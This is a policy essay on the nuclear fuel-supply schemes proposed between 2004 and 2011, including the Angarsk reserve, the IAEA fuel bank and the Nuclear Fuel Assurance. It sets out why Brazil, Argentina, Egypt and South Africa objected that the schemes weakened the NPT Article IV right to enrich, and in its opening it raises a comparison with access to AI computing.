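# Non-aligned states' objections to nuclear fuel assurances, and the case of AI computing access

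## Uranium enrichment, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states involved

A nuclear fuel assurance is a promise that a state will get reactor fuel or uranium enrichment services if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Between 2004 and 2011, supplier governments, an American foundation, an industry association and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, proposed about a dozen such schemes. They hoped that countries with an assured fuel supply would see less need to build enrichment plants. Many of the intended beneficiaries, including Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa, objected because they thought the schemes would weaken a right protected by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The episode is also relevant to the newer question of whether states would give up their own AI capacity in return for remote use of AI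 chips in another country.

### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the lighter form that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers want around 90%. Enrichment raises that share. To make fuel, producers mill the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, convert it into uranium hexafluoride gas, enrich the gas, and turn the result into pellets for fuel rods.

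Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges. A rotor spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the gas near the axis becomes richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas only slightly, operators link hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, with each stage passing richer gas to the next. An operator who has made reactor fuel can use the same machines to reach 90% uranium-235, either by feeding the enriched gas back in or by rearranging the pipes between the machines.

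The arithmetic is less reassuring than the gap between 4% and 90% suggests. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), using a function of the uranium-235 share x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Enriching F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of depleted waste takes P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed) separative work units (SWU), where V is a function of the uranium-235 concentration. With natural uranium as feed and waste at 0.3% uranium-235, a kilogram at 4% takes about 5.3 SWU and a kilogram at 90% about 193. Producing that kilogram at 90% requires about 27 kilograms at 4%, if the leftovers, which are about as rich as natural uranium, are fed back into the plant. Making those 27 kilograms takes 143 of the 193 SWU, so roughly three-quarters of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium is enriched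 enough for a reactor. This is because the plant starts with about 218 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of final product, and most of that mass has been removed by the time the uranium reaches 4%.

A large reactor of 1,000 megawatts uses about 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU, below 20% uranium-235) a year, which takes about 105,000 separative work units (SWU) to produce. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more, as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. Producing that amount at 90% enrichment takes about 5,400 SWU. A plant just big enough to fuel one such reactor could therefore make enough material for nearly twenty bombs if it spent a year at full capacity producing 90% enriched uranium instead.

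Arguments about the spread of nuclear weapons turn to enrichment much more often than to reactors. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the concern to the fact that the same facilities can produce both reactor fuel and material for weapons. Reprocessing, the chemical recovery of plutonium from used fuel, raises the same difficulty, though the fuel schemes were mostly about enrichment.

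Franceschini (2012), in *The NPT Review Process and Strengthening the Treaty*, listed five worries about national enrichment and reprocessing plants. A state that owns one could make a weapon quickly if it chose to. Inspectors of large reprocessing plants cannot account for every kilogram of nuclear material. Hidden enrichment plants give off few physical signs. Neighbours may build plants of their own as a precaution. The plants' products could attract terrorists. Better physical security can address only the last worry. The others apply even to a government with a spotless record, because they concern what a later government could do with the plant, and a state that has always kept its promises can fairly take that as an insult.

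### The treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. In May 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

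Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), bars nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars all other parties from receiving or making nuclear weapons, or seeking help to make them. Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards, meaning IAEA accounting and inspection, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also bars every party from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. Safeguards must avoid "hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties", a phrase that developing countries could later use to argue against export restrictions.

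Article IV sets out the other side of the treaty's bargain. Its first paragraph protects an "inalienable right" to pursue nuclear research and to produce and use nuclear energy, as long as the purpose is peaceful. Parties hold this right "without discrimination" but must exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II. In the second paragraph, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so agree to help develop peaceful uses elsewhere, with particular regard to developing areas. The treaty does not contain the word "enrichment", and governments disagree about how far the right to "production" reaches.

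Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and assigns no one to check compliance. By contrast, Article III gives a non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring its safeguards agreement into force.

Franceschini described the usual understanding of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament and a share in civil nuclear technology. He also noted a minority view, influential in Washington under George W. Bush, that the treaty is about stopping proliferation and was never a bargain. The non-aligned states hold that the bargain is real and that they have received less than they were promised. For decades they complained mainly about disarmament,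 but Franceschini found that by the treaty's 2010 review conference, peaceful uses took up more of the final document than any other subject.

Article IV is nearly impossible to amend, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any narrowing of the right would therefore have to happen in practice, through export rules, supply conditions and the gradual growth of a norm. Governments that wanted to keep the right intact had some reason to watch arrangements that appeared to be only about fuel.

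### The IAEA and its Board

The IAEA began work in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such a body at the United Nations. Its founders gave it the tasks of spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and making sure that its help served no military purpose. They also expected it to hold nuclear material, so the legal basis for a fuel bank dates from the Agency's founding. Under the IAEA Statute, members may place material at the Agency's disposal, and the Agency may store it and have it delivered to other members, without letting large amounts build up in any one country. The objection to conditions on assistance also has a basis in the Statute, which requires the Agency to respect the sovereign rights of states and forbids it to attach political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute.

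Two bodies govern the Agency. The General Conference meets once a year, and every member has one vote. It approves the budget and amendments to the Statute, elects part of the Board, and can discuss and make recommendations on any matter. The Board of Governors has 35 members, meets several times a year and runs the Agency. It decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. The Board voted on the fuel schemes, so a developing country without a Board seat could speak about them in the General Conference but had no vote in the Board's decision.

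Each year the outgoing Board designates as members the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced state from each of eight world areas not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms: five from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and the Pacific, and two from areas that rotate. An elected member cannot stand for the next term. The states in each area usually agree among themselves whose turn it is.

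Developing countries objected to this arrangement before it took effect. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts from the archives how India's delegate warned during the 1956 talks on the Statute that a Board run by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. The complaint has continued through several enlargements of the Board, which had 23 seats for about 60 members in 1957 and has 35 for about 180 now. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats, and the United States replied that technical advancement and financial contributions should count alongside geography. Niger answered that it would be absurd for regions that included the principal uranium producers to go unheard. An amendment to enlarge the Board passed in 1999, but by 2025 only 68 states had accepted it out of the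 120 needed, and the threshold rises with each new member of the Agency.

The technological test is applied in practice and leaves little room for a state's conduct to count against it. In June 2026, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), the European Union called Russia's designated seat unacceptable while Russia was violating another member's territory, but still took note of the decision as one founded on the Statute. Technical achievement therefore has political value for a middle-ranking nuclear country. The Statute does not mention enrichment as a criterion, but mastering it is an obvious way to look advanced, and a country that renounced it might weaken its claim to a lasting seat.

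Several of the objecting states have been voting members of the IAEA Board of Governors, and Brazil and Argentina have long sat on it regularly. Mayhew lists Brazil and South Africa in designated seats for 1973 and Argentina in an elected one. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt sat on the Board for 2025–2026 (IAEA, 2025). Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Brazil among the eleven states elected in September 2026 for the following two years.

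### The Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77

A group of mostly newly independent states founded the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) in 1961 to avoid becoming pawns of the major powers. Its members coordinate their positions on nuclear questions at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences and in Vienna, where the IAEA is based. *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a page that the American foundation Nuclear Threat Initiative maintained until April 2026, lists 121 members. Chile has since left. In August, Palazzo (2026), in *Chile se retiró del Movimiento de Países No Alineados de las Naciones Unidas*, reported the foreign ministry's explanation that the movement belonged to a different global context and did not address present challenges.

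Egypt was a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), and South Africa joined in 1994, after apartheid. Brazil has never been a member, and Argentina was a member from 1973 to 1991. Both are now listed as observers by NAM CSSTC, the movement's centre for technical cooperation, and in *Members and other participants*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Writers on the subject often miss this, including Franceschini, who called Argentina and Brazil NAM countries.

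The four countries were linked in Vienna by the Group of 77 (G-77), the developing countries' negotiating group in the United Nations system. The group was named for its 77 founding members in 1964 and has since grown well beyond that number. All four belong to its chapter at the IAEA. Brazil and Argentina acted there largely through the G-77, which had already spoken for developing countries in the 1977 dispute over Board seats. "Non-aligned" is therefore a loose label for the opposition to fuel assurances, since Brazil and Argentina, two of its most capable members, had enrichment programmes of their own but stood outside the Non-Aligned Movement.

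### The market for enrichment

The schemes supplemented a commercial market that already worked. The International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament*, written in 2010 for that year's treaty review, counted 439 power reactors in 30 countries. Four companies did most of the commercial enrichment, at plants in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil, India, Iran and Japan could also enrich uranium but were not major sellers. Reactor owners negotiated with sellers directly or through brokers, and often bought each stage of fuel production separately.

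Most of these states bought enrichment because building their own plants made no commercial sense. At around $150 per SWU, roughly the 2010 price, enriching a year's fuel for a large reactor cost about $16 million, while a commercial-scale plant costs billions and needs many reactors to use its output. Buying also spared governments years of research into a technology that suppliers guard closely. Supply was dependable too, and the International Peace Institute judged that the market worked well and that sellers rarely refused fuel for political reasons. This weakens the case for new guarantees and, at least for a country with one or two reactors, the economic case for national enrichment. Such a country might still want its own plant to avoid depending on six supplier states, most of them allied with one another.

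The fuel assurance schemes that reached a vote in the Board offered states a guarantee that was free on paper, and they did not require any state to give up enrichment. Russia offered to pay for keeping one reserve of fuel, and donors offered more than $150 million for another. States that had no use for the fuel did not have to take it. Yet when the Board voted on the Russian reserve in November 2009, eight members opposed it and three abstained.

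## The fuel-supply schemes proposed between 2004 and 2011

The idea of guaranteeing reactor fuel was about thirty years old when governments returned to it. After India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974, and with many governments expecting a boom in nuclear power, the IAEA and its members spent the next decade studying how countries might share sensitive nuclear plants. An IAEA study of regional fuel centres, begun in 1975, compared joint reprocessing plants with national ones. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from 1977 to 1980, looked at long-term supply guarantees, back-up arrangements and an international fuel bank. Another expert group examined the storage of plutonium under IAEA supervision, and a Committee on Assurances of Supply met from 1980 to 1987. Yudin found that these studies mostly judged joint arrangements to be technically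 and economically workable. Governments did not act on the studies, partly because they lacked the political will and partly because some states would not give up sovereign control of nuclear technology.

### President Bush's plan and ElBaradei's three stages

Interest in fuel-supply schemes revived after a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2002. Libya then admitted to a weapons programme, and investigators found that a network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, described the network and blamed a "loophole" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that let governments produce bomb material under cover of a civilian programme.

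To close it, Bush wanted the leading exporters to give states reliable fuel at reasonable cost "so long as those states renounce enrichment and reprocessing". He also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree common rules for exporting nuclear technology, to refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state without a full-scale working plant. A country without a plant would therefore have been unable to buy one, and would have had to promise not to build one to get the fuel guarantee. The treaty already divides states by whether they had exploded a bomb before 1967, and Bush's plan would have divided them again by whether they could enrich uranium in 2004.

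Bush's speech left out most of what later schemes had to settle, including a stock of fuel and a procedure for states whose supply failed. Non-supplier states objected strongly to the plan, as did members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose objections were more awkward for Washington. The administration dropped the idea of denying enrichment and reprocessing technology to newcomers outright.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian who headed the IAEA until November 2009, had proposed something more sweeping four months before Bush spoke. In an October 2003 article, which the International Peace Institute quotes, he argued that enrichment and reprocessing should take place only in plants under multinational control, with an assurance that legitimate users would get their supplies. An expert group that he appointed in 2004 recommended, among much else, that the IAEA consider running a fuel bank.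 ElBaradei then set out a plan in three stages:

1. Governments would set up a system to guarantee fuel for power reactors and, if necessary, the reactors themselves.
2. They would agree to put all new enrichment and reprocessing under multilateral control.
3. They would convert the existing national plants to multilateral operation.

Under this plan the supplier states would eventually have given something up too, but a ban on new national plants could have bound everyone else for years before anyone converted a plant in France or Russia. ElBaradei gave a practical reason for that order in *Tackling the Nuclear Dilemma*, an interview with Arms Control Today, saying that it was much easier to stop building new plants than to work out what to do with the existing ones. Yudin thought that some non-supplier states would see a ban on new plants alone as an attempt by the states that already had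 the technology to keep others out.

According to RFE/RL's *Iran*, ElBaradei told a conference in Washington that a guaranteed fuel supply would remove a country's justification for making its own fuel and so solve 80% of the problem. He wanted to combine the guarantee with a ten-year moratorium on new enrichment and reprocessing plants.

By 2009 ElBaradei was presenting the supply guarantee separately from the later stages of his plan. In his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (ElBaradei, 2009), he said that a fuel bank should be open to every state that complied with its safeguards obligations, and that no state should have to give up treaty rights to use it. He named exclusive multilateral control of new plants as the next step. A government that wanted its own enrichment plant could therefore accept the bank's terms and still dislike the step ElBaradei hoped would follow.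 His successor, Yukiya Amano, barely mentioned the later stages, and the Agency's work narrowed to voluntary back-up supplies.

### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

In September 2005 the Bush administration again offered fuel to states that would forgo enrichment and reprocessing. It proposed a reserve of reactor fuel made by diluting up to 17 tonnes of highly enriched uranium left over from the weapons stockpile. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2006) later put the amount at 17.4 tonnes, which would yield about 300 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. American law required the reserve to stay under national control, and exported fuel would have carried the usual American conditions, such as the need for Washington's consent to reprocess it. Those conditions had caused trouble for some customers in the past, so the reserve offered them little that an ordinary American contract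 did not.

The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, announced in February 2006, was much larger. A consortium of what the Department of Energy called "fuel-cycle states" would supply fuel and reactors to "reactor states", which would refrain from enriching and reprocessing. The consortium would also take responsibility for the used fuel, in some versions by taking it back. This was attractive because used fuel is a political burden almost everywhere, and none of the other schemes made a specific offer to deal with it.

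The United States was in a poor position to make that offer because it had no working repository. By law, its planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada could take no more than 63,000 tonnes of used fuel before a second opened elsewhere, and the country's existing reactors would produce at least 100,000 tonnes. The administration proposed to develop a new kind of reprocessing and a new kind of reactor to burn the products. Yudin expected that to take several decades and massive investment, with no certainty of success. Reactor states would have had to give up enrichment well before they could receive the main benefit promised in return.

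When the partnership opened for signature in September 2007, its statement of principles no longer contained the renunciation condition. The signatories instead sought to create "a viable alternative to acquisition of sensitive fuel cycle technologies", and the statement stressed that they gave up no rights. Sixteen countries signed alongside the United States.

The earlier version of the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership may already have done some harm by encouraging countries to consider enrichment. Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa all expressed interest, and Yudin counted the partnership among the causes, since countries that expected the list of suppliers to close had a reason to become suppliers before it did. The Obama administration cancelled the partnership's US domestic programme in 2009, and in June 2010 the partners turned what was left into a discussion forum, the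 International Framework for Nuclear Energy Cooperation.

### The six-country concept

While Washington was promoting its partnership, the enrichment industry worked on the narrower problem of what to do when a supplier's own government stops a delivery. In May 2006 a working group of the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, proposed that the other enrichment companies make up the missing supply in equal shares, with government stocks as a last resort. The four leading enrichment companies were all represented in the group. To be eligible, a customer state had to commit not to develop, build or operate enrichment plants, a requirement the association removed in March 2009.

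In June 2006, six supplier states (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) proposed a looser version, known as the six-country concept. A customer or its supplier could approach the IAEA when a delivery stopped for reasons other than non-proliferation and the market could not restore it. The Agency would check that the cause was not commercial or technical and that the customer was eligible, then help find another seller. If none came forward, the customer could turn to reserves of low-enriched uranium, which governments might hold themselves. The six governments promised only to "endeavor to allow" exports from their own territory and, in principle, to avoid opposing exports by others.

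To be eligible, a customer needed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of non-nuclear-weapon states. It also needed an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had all declined to bring an Additional Protocol into force, so that requirement alone would have excluded them. The customer also could not be pursuing "sensitive fuel cycle activities", a phrase that the six left undefined.

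Whether this last criterion amounted to a renunciation condition depends partly on wording. No state had to formally give up any rights, and the American ambassador to the IAEA, Gregory Schulte, told Arms Control Today that the mechanism was for countries that had "chosen not to have enrichment capabilities". But a state that later chose to acquire them would have lost access to the mechanism, even though it kept the right to enrich.

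Japan, which enriched uranium for its own reactors but was not among the six, disliked the division into suppliers and recipients. In September 2006 it proposed adding an IAEA-run database that would let any member list the uranium, enrichment or fuel fabrication it could provide. The Agency would use the list to warn of shortages and put buyers in touch with sellers.

### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

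Russia made two offers at Angarsk, a Siberian town with an enrichment plant. One was the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, a company that Russia set up with Kazakhstan in May 2007 and in which other states can buy shares. Shareholders get either enriched uranium or a portion of the profits, but Russia does not share the enrichment technology. Kazakhstan and Ukraine each took 10%, which entitled each to 60,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, a little over half of what one large reactor needs. Russia at first aimed the centre chiefly at states that were not developing enrichment, but by 2011 membership did not restrict members' own enrichment plants.

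The Angarsk reserve is a separate stock of LEU for emergencies. Russia offered it in June 2007, and in November 2009 it became the first fuel bank to win the Board's approval. The IAEA and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, signed the agreement on 29 March 2010, and Rosatom finished filling the reserve that December. It holds 120 tonnes, enriched to between 2% and 4.95% uranium-235 to suit different reactors. According to NTI, that is enough for two full loads of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. The IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* (2010) valued the stock at roughly $250 million, and Russia also agreed to pay for storage, security and inspections.

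A state that has lost its supply for reasons neither technical nor commercial applies to the IAEA rather than to Russia. If the Director General finds that the state qualifies, he asks Russia to send the uranium to St Petersburg, where the IAEA transfers it to the buyer at the market price. Russia agreed to provide all the export licences. The buyer must be a non-nuclear-weapon state with safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities and no safeguards problem before the Board. The buyer does not need an Additional Protocol, and it may enrich uranium.

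### The IAEA's own bank

Russia owns the Angarsk uranium until it is sold. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wanted a reserve that belonged to the IAEA, and in September 2006 it offered $50 million to help create one. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to the foundation, according to Arms Control Today (2015). The offer required governments to add $100 million, or LEU of the same value, and the Board to approve the bank, both within two years. NTI's co-chairman, the former senator Sam Nunn, described the bank as a reserve for nations that had chosen to rely on foreign suppliers and so had no enrichment plants. But NTI did not require this of recipients, and it left the location, price and eligibility rules to the IAEA and its members.

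The pledges took two and a half years to arrive:

| Donor | Pledge | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $50 million | September 2006 |
| United States | $49.5 million | December 2007 |
| Norway | $5 million | February 2008 |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million | August 2008 |
| European Union | up to €25 million (about $32 million) | December 2008 |
| Kuwait | $10 million | March 2009 |

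Almost half of the governments' share came from the United States. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were the only donors outside Europe and North America, and neither had a power reactor at the time. The Agency missed the original deadline because it lacked pledges and the next two because the Board had not approved the bank, so NTI extended its offer by a year three times. The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* cited an IAEA estimate that $150 million would buy and deliver 60 to 80 tonnes, roughly one full core for a typical power reactor. That is about $2 million a tonne, close to the value the Agency gave the Russian stock.

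The process begins when a power plant loses its fuel supply. In the version that went to the Board in 2009, which the Carnegie Endowment (2009) examined, the disruption had to be unrelated to technical or commercial considerations. The criteria that the IAEA now publishes refer to "exceptional circumstances impacting availability and/or transfer", which leaves more room for interpretation. Under both versions, a state can apply to the bank only after it has failed to get LEU on the open market, from another government or by any other means.

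The Agency then checks the applicant's record:

- The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium from the bank.
- The IAEA's most recent annual safeguards report must have concluded that the state diverted no declared nuclear material.
- The Board must have no safeguards issue concerning that state under consideration.

These criteria exclude India, which accepts inspections at only some of its facilities. Like the criteria for the Angarsk reserve, they do not exclude states that enrich uranium or lack an Additional Protocol. The Board's 2010 decision expressly preserved national fuel-cycle rights.

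The Director General decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed, but the Board does not vote on each case. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the IAEA whom Yudin quotes, had argued for this arrangement because he considered the Board "eminently political". He warned that a powerful Board member that had cut off a customer would do its utmost to stop the Agency from stepping in.

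If its request is approved, the state signs a supply agreement and pays before delivery. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and it may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Board's 2010 terms set the price at the prevailing market rate, so the bank offers no saving over an ordinary contract. The IAEA describes the charge as the full cost of restocking the bank. At the 2010 estimate, the 20 tonnes a large reactor uses each year would have cost around $40 million.

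The uranium then leaves by train for a plant that can begin turning it into fuel. The bank stocks no finished fuel rods, because each reactor design needs its own kind. In 2010 the Board had not yet chosen a site, and only Kazakhstan had offered one. Kazakhstan later agreed to run the store at its Ulba Metallurgical Plant, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* gives the capacity as up to 90 tonnes.

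### The British Nuclear Fuel Assurance

The last scheme to reach the Board, in March 2011, was the "enrichment bond", which the United Kingdom had proposed in September 2006 and developed with Germany and the Netherlands. It involved no uranium. To deal with political risk in advance, the supplier's government would promise not to block an existing commercial contract. In the original proposal, supplier governments would have given the IAEA the final decision on whether an export could go ahead.

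The final text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), is more cautious. The supplier state, the recipient state and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside the commercial contract. The Director General confirms that the recipient is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and meets much the same safeguards tests as for the IAEA bank. The supplier's government then issues the export licence and promises not to revoke it unless its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it to. It must also suspend the licence whenever the Director General can no longer confirm that the recipient qualifies. The IAEA certifies the recipient, but it no longer makes the final decision on the export.

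The promises are also unequal in length. The supplier's assurance ends with the agreement, which lasts up to three years. The recipient's undertakings, including those not to re-export the fuel or reprocess it without the supplier's consent, continue afterwards. So does the supplier's right to demand the return of the uranium and any nuclear material produced from it if the recipient breaks its undertakings. A reactor runs for decades, so its owner would have to renew the assurance many times. However, the scheme costs almost nothing, and a state can use it alongside the fuel banks.

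### The withdrawal of the renunciation condition

None of the three schemes that the Board approved between 2009 and 2011 required a state to give up enrichment. Most earlier proposals from supplier governments and industry had required this, or had at least excluded states that enriched uranium.

| Scheme | Owner or provider | Stock | Trigger | Condition on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush plan (2004) | Supplier states | None specified | None specified | Renounce enrichment and reprocessing |
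| American reserve (2005) | United States | About 300 tonnes of LEU | Still undecided in 2011 | Forgo enrichment and reprocessing |
| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (2006) | Consortium of supplier states | None specified | None: a continuous service | Forgo enrichment and reprocessing; dropped September 2007 |
| World Nuclear Association (2006) | Enrichment companies | National stocks as a last resort | A government stops its own supplier | Forgo enrichment; dropped March 2009 |
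| Six-country concept (2006) | Supplier states and companies | Optional national reserves | IAEA finds a political interruption | Additional Protocol; no "sensitive" activities |
| Angarsk reserve (approved 2009) | Russia | 120 tonnes of LEU | IAEA Director General notifies Russia | Full safeguards, no open issue |
| IAEA bank (approved 2010) | IAEA | 60 to 80 tonnes of LEU planned | Director General accepts a request | Full safeguards, no open issue |
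| Nuclear Fuel Assurance (approved 2011) | Supplier's government | None | Licence issued in advance | Treaty membership, full safeguards, no open issue |

The change came in response to complaints. Horner and Meier reported in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* that many potential recipients objected to Bush's approach and that American officials eventually moved away from the word "renounce". The officials dropped the requirement but still aimed to dissuade countries from building enrichment plants, which helps explain why suspicion persisted. When the Board discussed the Russian and IAEA banks in June 2009, both proposals stated that recipients would keep their rights, but many of the critics still spoke of having to surrender them.

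In October 2007 the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council proposed a consortium that would enrich uranium for the whole Middle East in a neutral country outside the region. Members would have forgone national enrichment programmes in return for guaranteed supply. The proposal was mainly for Iran, which rejected it, and it went no further. Yudin knew of no other scheme from non-supplier states.

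The United States also kept trying to persuade individual countries to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Once the partnership's principles no longer required this, American officials offered help with finance, infrastructure and training to countries that would pledge to rely on the fuel market. In January 2009 the United Arab Emirates signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and promised to forgo domestic enrichment and reprocessing. It had pledged its $10 million to the IAEA fuel bank five months earlier.

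## Whether a fuel assurance can weaken the right to enrich

Nobody disputes that a government may give up enrichment by signing an agreement, as the United Arab Emirates did. Critics of the fuel schemes feared that a scheme could leave every right in place on paper and still make enrichment harder for a newcomer to start, or easier for other governments to condemn. Whether they were right depends on what Article IV protects, and governments have long read the article in two ways.

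### The reading that the right came before the treaty

The objectors' legal case appears most plainly in Argentina's *Multilateral nuclear fuel cycle arrangements* (2005), a working paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument has four steps:

1. States have a general right to develop technology, and they had it before the treaty existed.
2. Article IV recognises that right in the nuclear field. It does not grant it.
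3. A state loses part of such a right only by giving it up in an agreement.
4. In the treaty, the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons and nothing else.

If all four steps hold, enrichment for peaceful purposes is lawful, and only a further express agreement between the parties can restrict it.

The wording of the article supports the second step. It begins by ruling out any interpretation of the treaty that would affect the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which suggests that the right already existed. The third step follows a principle of international law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that courts may not presume restrictions on the independence of states.

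The first step is the weakest, because Argentina called the general right to technological development "unquestionable" but cited no source for it. The argument doesn't need that right, since a state may do whatever no rule forbids, and no rule forbids peaceful enrichment. But a freedom of that kind is weaker than a right, because other states have no duty to help a state exercise it and may attach conditions to any help they offer. Article IV promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, but the word "possible" leaves suppliers a good deal of discretion. So even if Argentina was right about enrichment, a supplier that offered guaranteed fuel only to states without enrichment plants would not clearly have broken the treaty.

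The negotiating record supports Argentina's position. Yudin cites William Foster, the chief American negotiator, who told the other delegations that Article IV would "promote, not discourage, national development" of peaceful uses. Foster had earlier rejected the suggestion that the suppliers wanted "an atomic super-commercial monopoly". In a diplomatic note of 17 November 1967, the Swiss government went further and listed activities that it understood Articles I and II not to restrict, including uranium enrichment and the extraction of plutonium for civil purposes.

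Lawyers usually turn to negotiating records when a treaty's text is unclear, as this treaty's is on enrichment. Foster had a motive for his assurances, since the United States needed the signatures of industrial countries that were worried about their nuclear industries. But those countries joined the treaty partly because of what he told them, which is a good reason to hold the United States to those assurances. The Swiss note carries less weight because it records one government's view.

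The legal scholar Daniel Joyner is a prominent defender of a strong right to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), he argued that the nuclear-weapon states had given non-proliferation more legal weight than the treaty does, at the expense of peaceful uses and disarmament.

### The reading that the right is conditional

The opposing reading rests on the wording of Article IV, which never mentions enrichment and protects nuclear energy only "for peaceful purposes" and "in conformity with Articles I and II", which ban spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. On this reading, a state has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but whether that right covers a particular enrichment plant depends on the plant's purpose and how well inspectors can monitor it.

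Yudin summarises a stronger version of this argument, used by advocates of trade controls. They argue that once a state has its own enrichment or reprocessing plant, nobody can rule out that it will make weapons material there. Selling it such a plant could therefore violate Articles I and II, whatever Article IV promises. In *The NPT and Plutonium* (1993), the American lawyer Eldon Greenberg had similarly argued that the treaty's prohibitions could reach a nominally civilian plutonium programme if it had no real economic justification and inspectors could not safeguard it effectively.

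Yudin agreed that inspectors struggle to account for material at plants that handle it in bulk, and he saw an "obvious tension" between the right and the treaty's prohibitions. But he found nothing in the text that unequivocally bans national enrichment or reprocessing. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enriched uranium under inspection for decades without the other parties treating it as a breach. The claim that the treaty forbids national enrichment as such is therefore hard to sustain.

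The narrower claim, that the right has conditions, is much stronger. Article IV mentions only Articles I and II, but the 2010 Review Conference said the right should be exercised in conformity with Articles I, II, III and IV. A state that breaks its safeguards obligations under Article III therefore cannot defend itself simply by citing Article IV. The parties made this condition explicit by agreement, as Argentina's theory requires.

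Both readings allow Argentina to run an inspected plant that makes reactor fuel, but they differ over whether a government has to explain why it wants one. Argentina thought each country could decide according to its own "national priorities and objectives". Under the conditional reading, a government with no plausible civilian need for a plant gives others reason to doubt that its purpose is peaceful. A guaranteed fuel supply reduces that need, so a fuel assurance could weaken a state's legal position under this reading, even if the state never accepted the assurance. Under Argentina's reading, the assurance would have no such effect.

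### How a voluntary scheme could affect the right

The most direct way a fuel assurance could weaken the right to enrich is by requiring recipients to renounce enrichment. Several early proposals included this condition, though none of the three schemes that the Board approved did. Argentina complained that such conditions would limit states "regardless of their record and conduct". A state that refuses the condition keeps the right to enrich and loses only the guarantee. That is a small loss for a country like Brazil, which can make some of its own fuel. The condition matters more to a country that has not yet decided whether to build an enrichment plant, because it would have to give up that option early to get the guarantee.

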